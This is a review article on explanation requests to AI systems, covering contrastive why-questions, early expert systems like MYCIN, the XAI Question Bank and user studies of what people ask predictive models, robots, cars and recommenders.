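# What users ask for when they request explanations from AI systems

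## What is an explanation request?

An explanation request is a question or instruction in which a person asks an AI system to account for its output, its workings or its evidence. Examples include "Why did you refuse my application?" and "Show me your source." Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) try to answer such requests. They work mostly on explanation methods, which are procedures that compute information about a model's behaviour, such as which of an applicant's details lowered a credit score.

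For example, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract at ten euros a month because a credit agency's automated check had found her creditworthiness too low, according to heise online's report *ECJ*. Her case went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled that the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

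Suppose a customer in her position could question the model directly, and the model uses her income, late payments and length of credit history. She might ask four questions.

A rejected applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" wants to know which details counted against her and how heavily each one counted. Perhaps three late payments accounted for most of the decision and a short credit history for the rest. That still doesn't tell her what would have been enough. If she asks "What should I change?", she needs a target, for example that the model would have accepted the same application with one late payment instead of three. If she asks "Would a higher income have helped?", she has already named the change and wants to know its effect. The true answer may be that her score hardly changes anywhere between 25,000 and 60,000 euros a year. "How do you know?" is the vaguest of the four questions.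 She may want to know about the past cases from which the model learned, how often its predictions are right, or where the agency got its record of her late payments.

### An explanation is an answer

Philosophers have long recognized that an explanation depends on the question being asked. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and compared the word "explanation" to the word "son". All sons are men, but calling a man a son relates him to a parent. Similarly, a list of feature scores is an explanation only if it answers somebody's question.

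The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this view into AI. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. Miller accepts the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but allows that explanations answer other questions too. He says that answering a what-question requires facts, answering a how-question requires simulating a change to see whether the event still happens, and answering a why-question requires mentally undoing what happened and imagining alternatives. He counts "what if" as a kind of how-question, but other authors give it its own category, so the categories differ between papers.

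Miller's main finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The reply "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

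The refused customer's "why" also has an unstated foil, and Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates the possibilities. The customer may mean "why refused rather than accepted?", which contrasts two outcomes for one person; "why me, when you accepted my sister?", which contrasts two people; or "why now, when you accepted me last year?", which contrasts two times. Each question needs a different comparison, so the sister's file is irrelevant to the question about last year.

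Knowing the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, allows a shorter explanation. To explain why an image shows a beetle rather than a spider, a system only has to say that the animal has six legs. It can leave out eyes, wings and stingers. Without a foil, it has to give all the causes. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because the philosopher Peter Lipton showed that answering this question also amounts to listing every cause of P. So a system that receives only "why?" has to guess the foil or ask for it.

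Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people ask some why-questions out of curiosity, simply to learn how something came about, and ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. The disagreement matters little for refused applicants, who presumably hoped for a different result, but it matters more for someone idly wondering how a recommendation system works.

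Miller adds that explanations are selected and social. They are selected because people expect one or two causes from a list that may be endless, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. A standard research dataset on credit risk describes each applicant by 23 features, and few people who ask "why?" want to hear about all 23. Explanations are social because they pass knowledge from one person to another in a conversation, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes and has already heard. Miller also found that statistics make poor explanations on their own. Telling the customer that people like her often default will not satisfy her unless someone also says why they do. This is a problem for machine learning, because a model's output is often based only on a statistical regularity.

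Almost all of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Miller's case for applying it to machines relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. This prediction seems plausible, but it needs checking against what users actually ask.

### Fifty years of sorting questions

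Developers were designing explanations around questions long before the term XAI existed. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on antimicrobial treatment by applying several hundred hand-written rules. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its first explanation feature was a debugging command, RULE, which printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then wrote a program to translate the rules into English so that physicians could read them too. Later, Randall Davis replaced RULE with the command WHY and added another, HOW.

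When MYCIN prompted a physician for a fact, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. This meant only "why do you need that?", and the program printed the rule that used the fact and the goal that the rule served. The physician could also type HOW to see which rules lay behind a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, lists nine things that such a program should be able to explain, including why it failed to make a certain decision and why it did not use a certain piece of information.

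A WHY question could be read in several ways, so MYCIN printed its interpretation before answering. It still misinterpreted some questions, especially the free-text ones it also accepted. When the MYCIN group reviewed inadequate answers in 1979 and 1980, it found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available and what had come up earlier.

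The MYCIN team had tried to anticipate users' questions. In the late 2000s, Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from people about context-aware software, meaning programs that react to a user's location, activity or surroundings. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020; not Tim Miller) describes how they gave crowdworkers scenarios, gathered their questions and sorted them into types: input, output, why, why not, how, what if, what else, certainty and control. "Why not" questions were common, which gives some support to Tim Miller's claim about foils.

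Liao and colleagues then matched question types like these to XAI methods and found that they needed two more. In a "how to be that" question, the user asks what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. In a "how to still be this" question, the user asks how much could change without altering the prediction. They turned the result into the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical user questions for use in interviews. The refused customer's "What should I change?" is a how-to-be-that question, and her question about income is a what-if question.

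*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on explainability and its users, describes a classification that still sorts explanations by the question they answer: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. It also notes that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms, although the meanings differ.

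### Three things that "explain" can ask for

Sorting explanation requests by question word misses an ambiguity in what people are asking for. In the spring of 1979, William Swartout had medical students and fellows at MIT run a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. They asked questions aloud as they thought of them, and Swartout answered as best he could. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, but the transcripts in his *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* show that people wanted quite different things.

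One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, adding, "That's a little lower than I anticipated." This user was asking for the *cause of the output*, with the higher number they had expected as a foil. Another asked why the program recommended reducing the dose for a while. Swartout replied that the patient had surgery coming up, and that surgery can make people more sensitive to digitalis. This user wanted a *justification*, a reason to think the advice was sound. A third user could not tell what "stable" renal function meant in the program, since the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but steadily. That user needed *help with the subject or the interface*.

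The digitalis program could answer the question about its calculation because its explanations were English versions of its code and the steps it had run. It could report, for example, that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because of high calcium, but not why high calcium calls for a smaller dose. The programmers had known the reason, but the program could run without it, just as a cook, in Swartout's comparison, can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His remedy was a second program that wrote the dosing program from medical facts and principles and recorded the reasons as it went.

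When asked a factual question, a chatbot will usually give supporting details along with the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation in the everyday sense, and points out that they describe why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it. In the XAI literature, an explanation is an account of how the model arrived at its output, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects that process.

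A true statement can justify a decision without faithfully explaining how the model reached it. Suppose a credit agency tells a customer that people with three late payments often default. That may be true, and a decent reason to refuse her a loan. But if the model gave her a low score because of her postcode, the statement doesn't faithfully explain the score. She would need a faithful explanation to challenge the decision, while a bank manager who only wants to know whether to lend might be satisfied with the justification.

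Users seldom say which sense of "explain" they mean. Kim and colleagues gave participants sample prompts to try on ChatGPT, and these prompts use the word in different senses. A user who types "Explain like I'm five" is asking for help with the subject, while one who types "Explain how confident you are in the answer" is asking how far to trust it. "Explain step by step" could be a request for a proof that the answer is right or for a record of how the model reached it, and many people who type it probably have no view on which they want.

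### Who asks

What a person means by "why?" depends largely on their role. Developers ask to find faults, which was the original purpose of MYCIN's RULE command, and they can read output that most other people would not understand. Professionals who use a system's output, such as doctors, must decide whether to act on it and are responsible for the result. The MYCIN project's history cites a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations to be the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

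People subject to a decision are in a weaker position because they did not choose the system and usually see only its decision about them. They may want to contest that decision or get a better one next time. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) designed the experiments in *Explanation Navigator* for this group. The data came from applications for home-equity credit, which participants did not know well, so the researchers presented the task as a request for a higher credit card limit.

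Unlike all of these, chatbot users normally start with a question about the world. Kim and colleagues, for example, had people ask ChatGPT questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The answer comes with an explanation whether or not the user wants one, and users ask for more, often for sources, when they doubt the answer or want to check it.

One person can belong to several groups, as a doctor who consults a chatbot does. Whoever supplies the explanation also has aims. Miller observes that explanations can serve to persuade, and that an explainer who wants trust may prefer a convincing reason to the true one. The MYCIN history lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. For example, a lender would like a refused customer to accept the decision, but she may be asking for an explanation because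 she does not accept it.

### The explanation methods

Xuan and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that no single type of explanation is likely to suit everybody, and the available methods provide different kinds. The basic division is between *local* explanations, which concern one prediction ("Why did you refuse me?"), and *global* explanations, which concern the model's general behaviour ("What do you look for in an applicant?"). The table describes each family of methods in a sentence and shows what the customer might read.

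| Method | What it gives | What the refused customer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (also local feature importance) | A score for each input feature saying how much it contributed to one prediction | Your late payments lowered your score most, then your short credit history. |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would have produced a different, specified output | With one late payment instead of three, the model would have accepted you. |
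| Feature-response curve (technically individual conditional expectation, or ICE) | A plot of the prediction for one case as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed | A nearly flat line for your score as income rises. |
| Example-based explanation | A similar case with the same outcome, or a nearly identical one with a different outcome | This applicant resembled you and also received a refusal. |
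| Global feature importance | The weight of each feature in the model as a whole | Across all applicants, late payments matter most. |
| Rule or tree approximation | A set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, that roughly imitates the model | Applicants with more than two late payments usually receive a refusal. |
| Self-explanation (also rationale) | A language model's own written account of why it gave an output | A paragraph of reasons, which may or may not be faithful. |

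The table has no row for the customer's question, "How do you know?" She may be asking where the data came from or how often the model is wrong. A language model could write a reply, but the other methods describe how a model's predictions depend on its inputs, which would not answer either question. Liao and colleagues put questions about training data and performance in their own categories, and the developer has to disclose the facts that answer them.

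## What do people say they want explained when researchers interview them?

Liao and colleagues built the XAI Question Bank by asking designers what questions users have. They interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, their employer, who worked on a total of 16 AI products. Most of these products helped people analyse data or make decisions, in fields such as medicine and supply chain management.

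Before the interviews, the researchers prepared questions by working backwards from existing explanation methods, and added some about training data, output and performance. In the interviews, each designer picked a product and listed the questions its users would ask. The researchers showed the designers cards with the prepared questions only after this, and asked whether users had raised those questions or might.

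The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fell into the prepared categories. Of the other 46, the researchers dropped 22 that made sense for only one product, such as a request to summarize an article, and put the remaining 24 in a category called "others". The prepared list, which started from existing methods, therefore covered almost three quarters of the questions, but some questions came up after the designers had seen the cards, which may have raised that share. A question also counted as covered if it belonged to a category, even if no method could answer it well.

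The table gives a sample question for each category and what the designers said about it. An "instance" is a single case, such as one loan application.

| Category | Sample question | What the designers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the data? | Users ask when they start using a system, and mainly want to know the data's limitations |
| Output | How can I best utilize the output of the system? | A frequent concern, especially early on |
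| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | Repeatedly ranked at the bottom |
| How (global) | What is the system's overall logic? | Many users only want the top features, or to know whether the system uses a certain one |
| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Often ranked at the top, and came up for every product |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Follows a surprising result |
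| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes to…? | Only three user questions for this category and the next two together |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | See "what if" |
| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | See "what if" |
| Others | What are the results of other people using the system? | Also covers changes to the system, follow-up questions and terminology |

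The low count for what-if questions is only weak evidence that users don't care about them. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Several designers liked the idea when they read the cards. One imagined supply chain managers adjusting a recommendation to see how their costs would change.

### What the designers found missing

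The designers were unhappy with the available answers to "why not?" One of them, who worked on a sales inventory tool, had tried LIME, a popular feature attribution method. She said LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast to an item's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would make any difference. Designers of text-based systems also complained that when a prediction was wrong, highlighting the words that led to it could make the error look even stranger.

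Users also disliked confidence scores, because a user who reads "67%" still doesn't know whether to rely on the answer. They wanted to know whether the model performed well enough for their purpose.

Some needs had little to do with how the model worked. A designer of supply chain software said that users want to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". This designer had instead imitated how doctors look for evidence: they find a published paper, check that it matches the patient, and read its findings on the treatment. Like the digitalis user who asked why the program advised a lower dose, these doctors wanted a justification.

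Liao and colleagues deliberately limited their prepared questions to what existing methods could address, because they wanted to learn how demand for available explanations appears in real products and where those explanations fall short. This is useful to designers who have to build with existing tools, but it makes most of the question bank a list of what XAI could do around 2020, plus whatever else the designers mentioned. The researchers say they cannot claim a complete analysis of users' needs, since they heard about users only through designers at one company.

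### Nine clinicians and an imaginary system

In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), IBM researchers proposed that design teams start by collecting questions from users. The team then groups and prioritizes the questions, matches the main groups to explanation methods, designs the interface, and tests it against what users said they needed. The researchers tried this process with a team that was building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

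The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from the company and five from a hospital, and asked them to imagine such a system and say what they would want to understand about it. The participants came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked what they could do about it. Five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance. They wanted to know which patients the system might get wrong, and none of them mentioned a standard measure such as accuracy.

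Participants each asked between three and twelve questions, and the researchers observed that experience with AI affected the number and breadth of their questions. One participant, who had worked extensively with AI systems, asked all twelve. She began with the patient's main risk factors, then asked what had worked for similar patients, and ended with the choice of algorithm and the demographics of the training data. She wanted to know when to trust her own experience over the prediction. With nine participants and one detailed example, the researchers' observation is more an impression than a measured effect. If it is right, though, people who know little about AI will ask fewer questions in interviews, even if they need just as much explained.

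"What can I do about it?" is listed in the bank under "how to be that", but the clinicians were asking how to make the patient safer, which is not the same as lowering the model's score. The team ran into this difference with its first design, which listed the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk. These included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. One participant had already warned that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then excluded features they considered unchangeable, and the team linked other features to resources, such as information about a vaccine for patients at risk of pneumonia.

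For teams that cannot reach many users, the researchers suggest using the Question Bank as a checklist, which they say a team could even do by itself. It takes little effort, but a team that does this is unlikely to discover a need that the bank leaves out.

### Watching people use a system

For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians using imgs.ai, a program that searches museum collections for similar images. Each spent about 25 minutes using it for their own research while thinking aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to say what they wanted explained. Three of the researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and noted what didn't fit.

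They added 11 questions. Two form a new category about the user interface: "What can I do with this system?" and "What does this button do?" Two are about settings that the user can change. Four are about the output: which museum a picture comes from, what range of material the system can return, how much it can return, and why it displays pictures before the user asks for any. The last three are about how updates have changed the system, whether it learns from the user's behaviour, and who made it. The art historians often asked about the makers.

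A question about a button can be a request for explanation, even if it seems to belong in a manual. The art historians couldn't interpret the results without knowing what they had just told the program to do, much as Swartout's user couldn't follow the digitalis program without knowing what it meant by "stable". Sipos and colleagues note that the IBM researchers left out usability needs because existing guidelines gave no advice on how to meet them. They object that users have these needs whether or not anyone knows how to meet them. That seems right for a catalogue of what users want, although the question bank had a narrower aim.

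One weakness of observing users is that researchers must decide what they were asking for. Sipos and colleagues often matched the same statement to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and needed long discussions to tell some questions apart. The number of questions counted in each category therefore depends partly on who sorts them.

### Questioning a car

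In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) had 17 people question what they thought was an autonomous vehicle. Each person watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windshield, two uneventful, two with a near-crash and two with a crash. After each video, they could type questions to the car. The videos came from a study of ordinary human driving, and a hidden researcher wrote the answers using experts' notes on each video (a Wizard-of-Oz design). The participants asked over 300 questions, which fell into five groups.

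| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To repair their trust after an incident | 23.9% | Did you record their license number? |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | How often can you detect road signs? |
| To check a guess about what happened | 18.5% | Did the rain affect your braking ability? |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit? |
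| To know the car's status and surroundings | 15.5% | Are your sensors working? |

Explicit "why not" and "what if" questions were rare, but many of the challenges clearly implied an alternative. Someone who asks "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" thinks their own car should have waited. This fits Miller's claim that people want contrastive explanations. A system that looks for the words "why not" would therefore miss most of the contrasts.

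The percentages reflect the choice of videos, two thirds of which showed a crash or near-crash. The setup also prompted some questions. For example, one participant asked whether another vehicle had hit the car, which a real passenger would presumably have felt. A more reliable finding is that people asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main question, so an interviewer who writes down only the first question would miss most of what they wanted to know.

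The researchers then tested whether answers help. They divided 83 people into four groups, which watched videos of crashes and near-crashes and took a quiz on what had happened. One group got no explanation and had a median score of 57. A group that read an account of each incident scored 65, and so did a group that read the account and could also question a language model. The group that could only question the model scored 58, which was not a statistically significant difference from the group with no explanation.

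The quiz favoured the written accounts because the quiz and the accounts came from the same expert notes. Still, the people who could only ask questions had access to those facts too, and 58% of their questions were not directly about the incident they had just watched. Many were about autonomous vehicles in general, and the language model, a long-outdated version of GPT-3, often answered these wrongly. So the questions people choose to ask may not get them the information they need to understand an event.

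### Interviews about generative AI

*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) reports nine workshops with 43 software engineers about tools that write code. The workshops covered three uses: turning a description into code, translating code between programming languages, and completing code as the programmer types. The researchers identified 11 categories of explanation needs and compared them with the needs already known for predictive models.

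Chatbot users seem less interested in how the model works. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about their experience with one of six chatbots and let them suggest improvements in their own words. Many wanted shorter answers. Some asked for the chatbot to display its reasoning, while others wanted that to be optional.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analyzed the risks that users reported about chatbots and found that only 1.23% concerned explanations. Many users cared about explanations only when the stakes were high and they needed to verify an answer. One wrote, "Probably an average user wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic." Because the figure counts worries, it doesn't measure how often users ask a chatbot "why?" But it does suggest that interviews about explanations make the subject seem more pressing than it would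 if users were left to raise it themselves.

Interviewers can ask what users want without mentioning explanations. When Kim and colleagues interviewed people who were using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, they asked, "What would help you gain more confidence in your answer?" Users could name a source, a second opinion or nothing at all. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people using AI agents, which carry out tasks such as planning and shopping. Its scheme for sorting user behaviour has one label for doubting whether links and data are trustworthy and another for asking the agent to cite sources that the user can check, both of which are versions of "How do you know?"

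In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues found gaps in research on what different audiences need from explanations of language models, including how those needs change over time.

### Does the list put questions in people's heads?

People who are shown a list of questions may simply repeat questions from it. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of this. Its 24 participants had little or no experience of AI and included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Before voting on whether to adopt the system, each participant could question a researcher for half an hour. They had no help for the first 15 minutes, then were given a shortened version of the Question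 Bank.

The list changed what people asked. Most questions about the training data, and all the questions about how reliable the predictions were, came after people had seen the list. They copied some questions from it word for word. It also prompted 14 questions about machine learning concepts, such as what it means to "train" a system on data. But people asked about errors and limitations without the list, and most questions about which features the system considers also came before they saw it.

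The participants asked 158 questions about the system's purpose, deployment and everyday use, which the question bank mostly leaves out. One participant asked what the authorities expected from the employment algorithm, and another asked whether you can shower with the wristband. People who saw the system as risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The questions also depended on the system. Of the 31 questions about input features, 28 concerned the employment algorithm.

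The question bank can help people identify what they already want explained. Several participants told Schmude and colleagues that they had failed to understand something important about the system but couldn't say what was missing. Participants also said the bank was very useful because it raised points they had not considered. However, picking a question from a card shows only that someone finds it relevant after reading it. The IBM researchers partly addressed this limitation by collecting the designers' own questions before showing them the cards.

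Imagining a system is also a poor substitute for using one. Several of the novices said they would have to see the system in practice to be sure of their decision, and one said that problems always show up in practical use. The Austrian employment agency had put its algorithm on hold in 2021 without using it live, so the algorithm had not assessed any of the job-seekers in the study. Some participants asked how it would handle their own case, but the researchers had no individual predictions to show and had therefore removed the question bank's "why", "why not" and "what if" questions from the list.

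## What do people ask when they can question a predictive model freely?

In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) gave people a prediction of their chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic and let them type whatever they liked about the prediction.

The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Users told a chatbot their age, gender, ticket class and other details, or played one of two ready-made passengers, and the chatbot replied with their predicted chance of survival. It could also draw one plot showing how much each detail contributed to the prediction and another showing how the prediction changed with a single detail, such as age. Kuźba and Biecek included the plots to start conversations. They mainly wanted to find out what else people would ask, so they let users type any question, even one the chatbot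 could not answer.

Kuźba and Biecek analysed two weeks of conversations. After discarding irrelevant ones and those with fewer than three messages from the user, they had 621 dialogues containing 5,675 queries. They counted any message from the user as a query, including statements such as "I'm 20 year old woman". The median dialogue had seven queries, and the longest had 83. They grouped similar queries by hand, then counted the dialogues in which each type appeared at least once.

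| Type of query | Example or description | Dialogues | Share of 621 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my chance so low? | 73 | 11.8% |
| What if | What if I'm older? | 72 | 11.6% |
| What do you know about me | The chatbot suggested this one | 57 | 9.2% |
| Questions about the data | How many women survived? | 54 | 8.7% |
| Feature importance | Does gender influence the survival chance? | 31 | 5.0% |
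| How to improve | What should I do to survive? | 24 | 3.9% |
| Class comparison | Are men more likely to die than women? | 22 | 3.5% |
| Who has the best score | Who is most likely to survive? | 20 | 3.2% |
| Model-related | The algorithm, the code or the accuracy | 14 | 2.3% |
| Contrastive | Why two passengers have different predictions | 1 | 0.2% |
| Plot interaction | Follow-up questions about a plot on the screen | 0 | 0% |
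| Similar cases | What about people similar to me? | 0 | 0% |

"Why" was the most common type of question, but it appeared in only about 12% of dialogues, even though the category also included requests such as "explain it to me" and "how was this calculated?"

What-if questions were almost as common, though they hardly came up in the IBM interviews. People probably find it easier to think of a what-if question when they have a working model to try it on. Some Titanic users also tested alternatives without asking a what-if question. They entered different passenger details, asked for a new prediction and compared the results themselves, so the count of 72 understates how many people were interested in alternatives.

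### What the counts leave out

The counts in the table add up to 368, and one dialogue could contain several types, so at most 368 dialogues contained any of them and at least 253, about two in five, contained none. Many of the users in the dialogues with none presumably typed in a passenger's details, read the prediction and perhaps tried another passenger. They may not have wanted an explanation, or they may have wanted one but not thought to ask a chatbot. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people want to know why. The counts also don't measure persistence, because a user who asked ten what-if questions in one dialogue counted once.

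Most of the users came from the data science community or used R, a programming language for statistics. Such users routinely check how a dataset is distributed before they trust a model, which may explain why 54 dialogues included questions about the data. Their background makes the low count for questions about the model more surprising, since they could have understood an answer about the algorithm.

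The chatbot also influenced what people asked. A button suggested "What do you know about me?", which partly explains why 57 dialogues contained that question. Some users may have seen a demonstration of the chatbot beforehand. The two most common types, "why" and "what if", were also the ones its two plots could answer. Kuźba and Biecek may have guessed correctly what people would want, but users may also have learned which kinds of questions worked and asked more of them.

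Finally, nobody's life or money depended on the prediction. "How to improve" appeared in only 24 dialogues, but this may be because users could not change the outcome of a shipwreck in 1912. A customer who has just lost a phone contract has more reason to ask how to get a different result.

Some users asked about attributes that were not among the model's features, such as nationality, race and income. A feature attribution cannot answer these questions because it only scores the features that the model has. The chatbot could truthfully reply that the model did not use income, but this alone would be misleading because income is closely related to ticket class and fare, which the model did use. To find out whether a model treats poorer people differently, the user would need to compare its predictions for richer and poorer people. Kuźba and Biecek suggest fairness as an area where conversations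 with models would be useful.

### Do people say what they expected instead?

Kuźba and Biecek labelled only one question in 621 dialogues as contrastive, but they used the label only for questions about why two cases received different predictions. The count is therefore not strong evidence against Miller's claim that why-questions are contrastive. A refused customer's "why me, when you accepted my sister?" would count, while "why refused rather than accepted?" would not. They classified "why is my chance so low?" as a "why" question, although anyone who asks this presumably expected a higher chance. Users also compared passengers more often in fragments, such as "what about Jack", than in full contrastive questions.

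*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) used a much broader definition of "contrastive" and got nearly the opposite result. The researchers showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, packages travelling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and the researchers classified 151 (89.9%) as contrastive.

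But in many cases the researchers supplied the contrast. If a participant asked why the plan included an action, the researchers read the question as "why include it rather than leave it out?" Questions about including or omitting an action made up 92 of the 151. Under this rule, almost any why-question about a decision counts as contrastive, so the 89.9% is weak evidence about what participants had in mind. Only 35 questions named a different action that the participant had expected. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

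The broad definition makes sense for planning software, despite Lipton's objection to "rather than not P". A planner can respond by producing a second plan that omits the action the user asked about and showing the two side by side, so the user can see what would be lost without it.

Explicit contrasts were also in the minority in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), where 28% of why-questions stated an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" The study collected 1,893 questions by showing 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots doing chores and asking what they would want the robot to be able to answer.

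In both studies, people named an alternative in between a fifth and a third of their why-questions. They may well have had one in mind when they asked the rest, but finding out would take a study that asked them what they had expected. Either way, most users will not state the contrast, which is a practical problem for anyone building an explainer. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest inferring it from the situation. If a user asks "Why did you choose the orange?", the robot can check what other fruit was on the table.

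### Facts before reasons

Most research on explainable robots concerns why-questions, but these made up only 9.8% of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, even though the instructions for half the questions called for ones that would make the robot explain itself. The largest category (21.4%) was about details of what the robot had done, such as "What temperature did you cook the food at?" The next largest were questions about what else the robot could do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). Another 6.4% asked how the robot knew something, such as how it could tell clean dishes from dirty ones.

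Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, found an even stronger preference for facts. They recruited 20 students who did not study computer science but had played StarCraft, a strategy game in which two sides build armies. In pairs, the students watched a 16-minute recording of a match and tried to understand how one player made decisions. The researchers had told them that this player was an AI, but it was a human professional. The students could pause, rewind and move around the map, and they talked aloud as they went.

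The students asked 202 questions aloud, and 148 were about what was happening, such as "So he just killed a scout right?" Only 21, about 10%, were about why the player had or had not done something. Penney and colleagues had expected more of these, because earlier research using the same question types had found "why" and "why not" to be the most popular. The students were talking to each other, with no system there to answer, so their questions show what they wanted to know while trying to make sense of an AI but are not quite requests to one.

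In contrast, Krarup and colleagues' participants asked 157 why-questions and only 11 that began with "what" or "how". A likely explanation is that they already knew the facts, because the researchers had described each scenario in detail and participants rewatched a short animation until they had no more questions. People need to know that something happened before they can ask why, and the StarCraft students had to search a large map for events and sometimes missed important ones. Krarup and colleagues also told participants to ask only about the plan's actions and decisions, but this is a less likely explanation. They gave that instruction only after the first animation, and participants had already asked almost nothing except why-questions about it.

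People's questions also vary with their experience. In the robot study, self-described novices asked more about what the robot had done and the state of the house, while those with more experience asked more about how it made decisions and how it would cope with difficulties.

How often people ask a question is also a poor guide to how much they care about the answer. Wachowiak and colleagues had participants rate the importance of each question they wrote. What-if questions such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" were rare, with 77 in the dataset. But they belonged to the category participants rated highest, which covered possible problems and how the robot avoids mistakes. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating. Ranking the Titanic questions by importance might have produced a different order from the one in the table.

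### Questions about the hotel

A recommender system predicts what a user will like, so we might expect people to ask how it reached its conclusions. *Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) tested this with a Wizard-of-Oz study, like the one with the imaginary car. Twenty people ranked the things they cared about most in a hotel, received six recommendations and typed questions into a chat box. A hidden researcher replied, using software that assembled answers from guests' reviews.

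The researchers had told participants that the chat box was for explaining the reasons behind the recommendations. Yet participants most often asked for a fact about one hotel, such as whether it had a pool (29 of 81 questions). In another 14 questions, they asked why the system had recommended a particular hotel. They asked no what-if questions and none about how accurate the predictions were.

When these users made comparisons, they seldom named both sides. They asked questions like "Which hotel has the best customer service?" more often than they asked how one named hotel differed from another. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler point out that this fits poorly with the view that explanations mainly answer questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" Such questions are also harder for a system to answer, because it has to compare every hotel on the list and still keep the answer short.

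The same pattern held in a much larger study with a working system instead of a hidden person. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler's *ConvEx-DS* collected 1,806 usable questions from 298 people, who each saw ten recommended hotels. Only 24 questions, about 1.3%, were about the system rather than the hotels. Participants had to ask at least five questions to get paid, so they probably asked some just to reach the minimum, but even people who were short of ideas rarely asked about the algorithm.

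Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler think this has to do with hotels. Guests can't fully judge a hotel until they have stayed there, so they care more about what other guests thought than about how the software ranked it. A poor choice of hotel is also less serious than a refused loan. Both reasons seem plausible, though neither study tested them by comparing hotels with something else.

A user who asks "Does Hotel Julian have a pool?" isn't requesting an explanation in the strict sense, because they aren't asking the system to account for anything. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest that some factual questions are implicit what-if questions, and that "Which hotel has a gym?" could mean "What if the system knew that I care about gyms?" That reading is generous, and a simpler one is that people were deciding where to stay, so a fact about the hotel helped them more than a fact about the recommender.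 When the system answered a why-question, it reported, for instance, that 86% of comments about the location were positive. Someone choosing a hotel can use this as a justification whether or not they care how the system produced the ranking.

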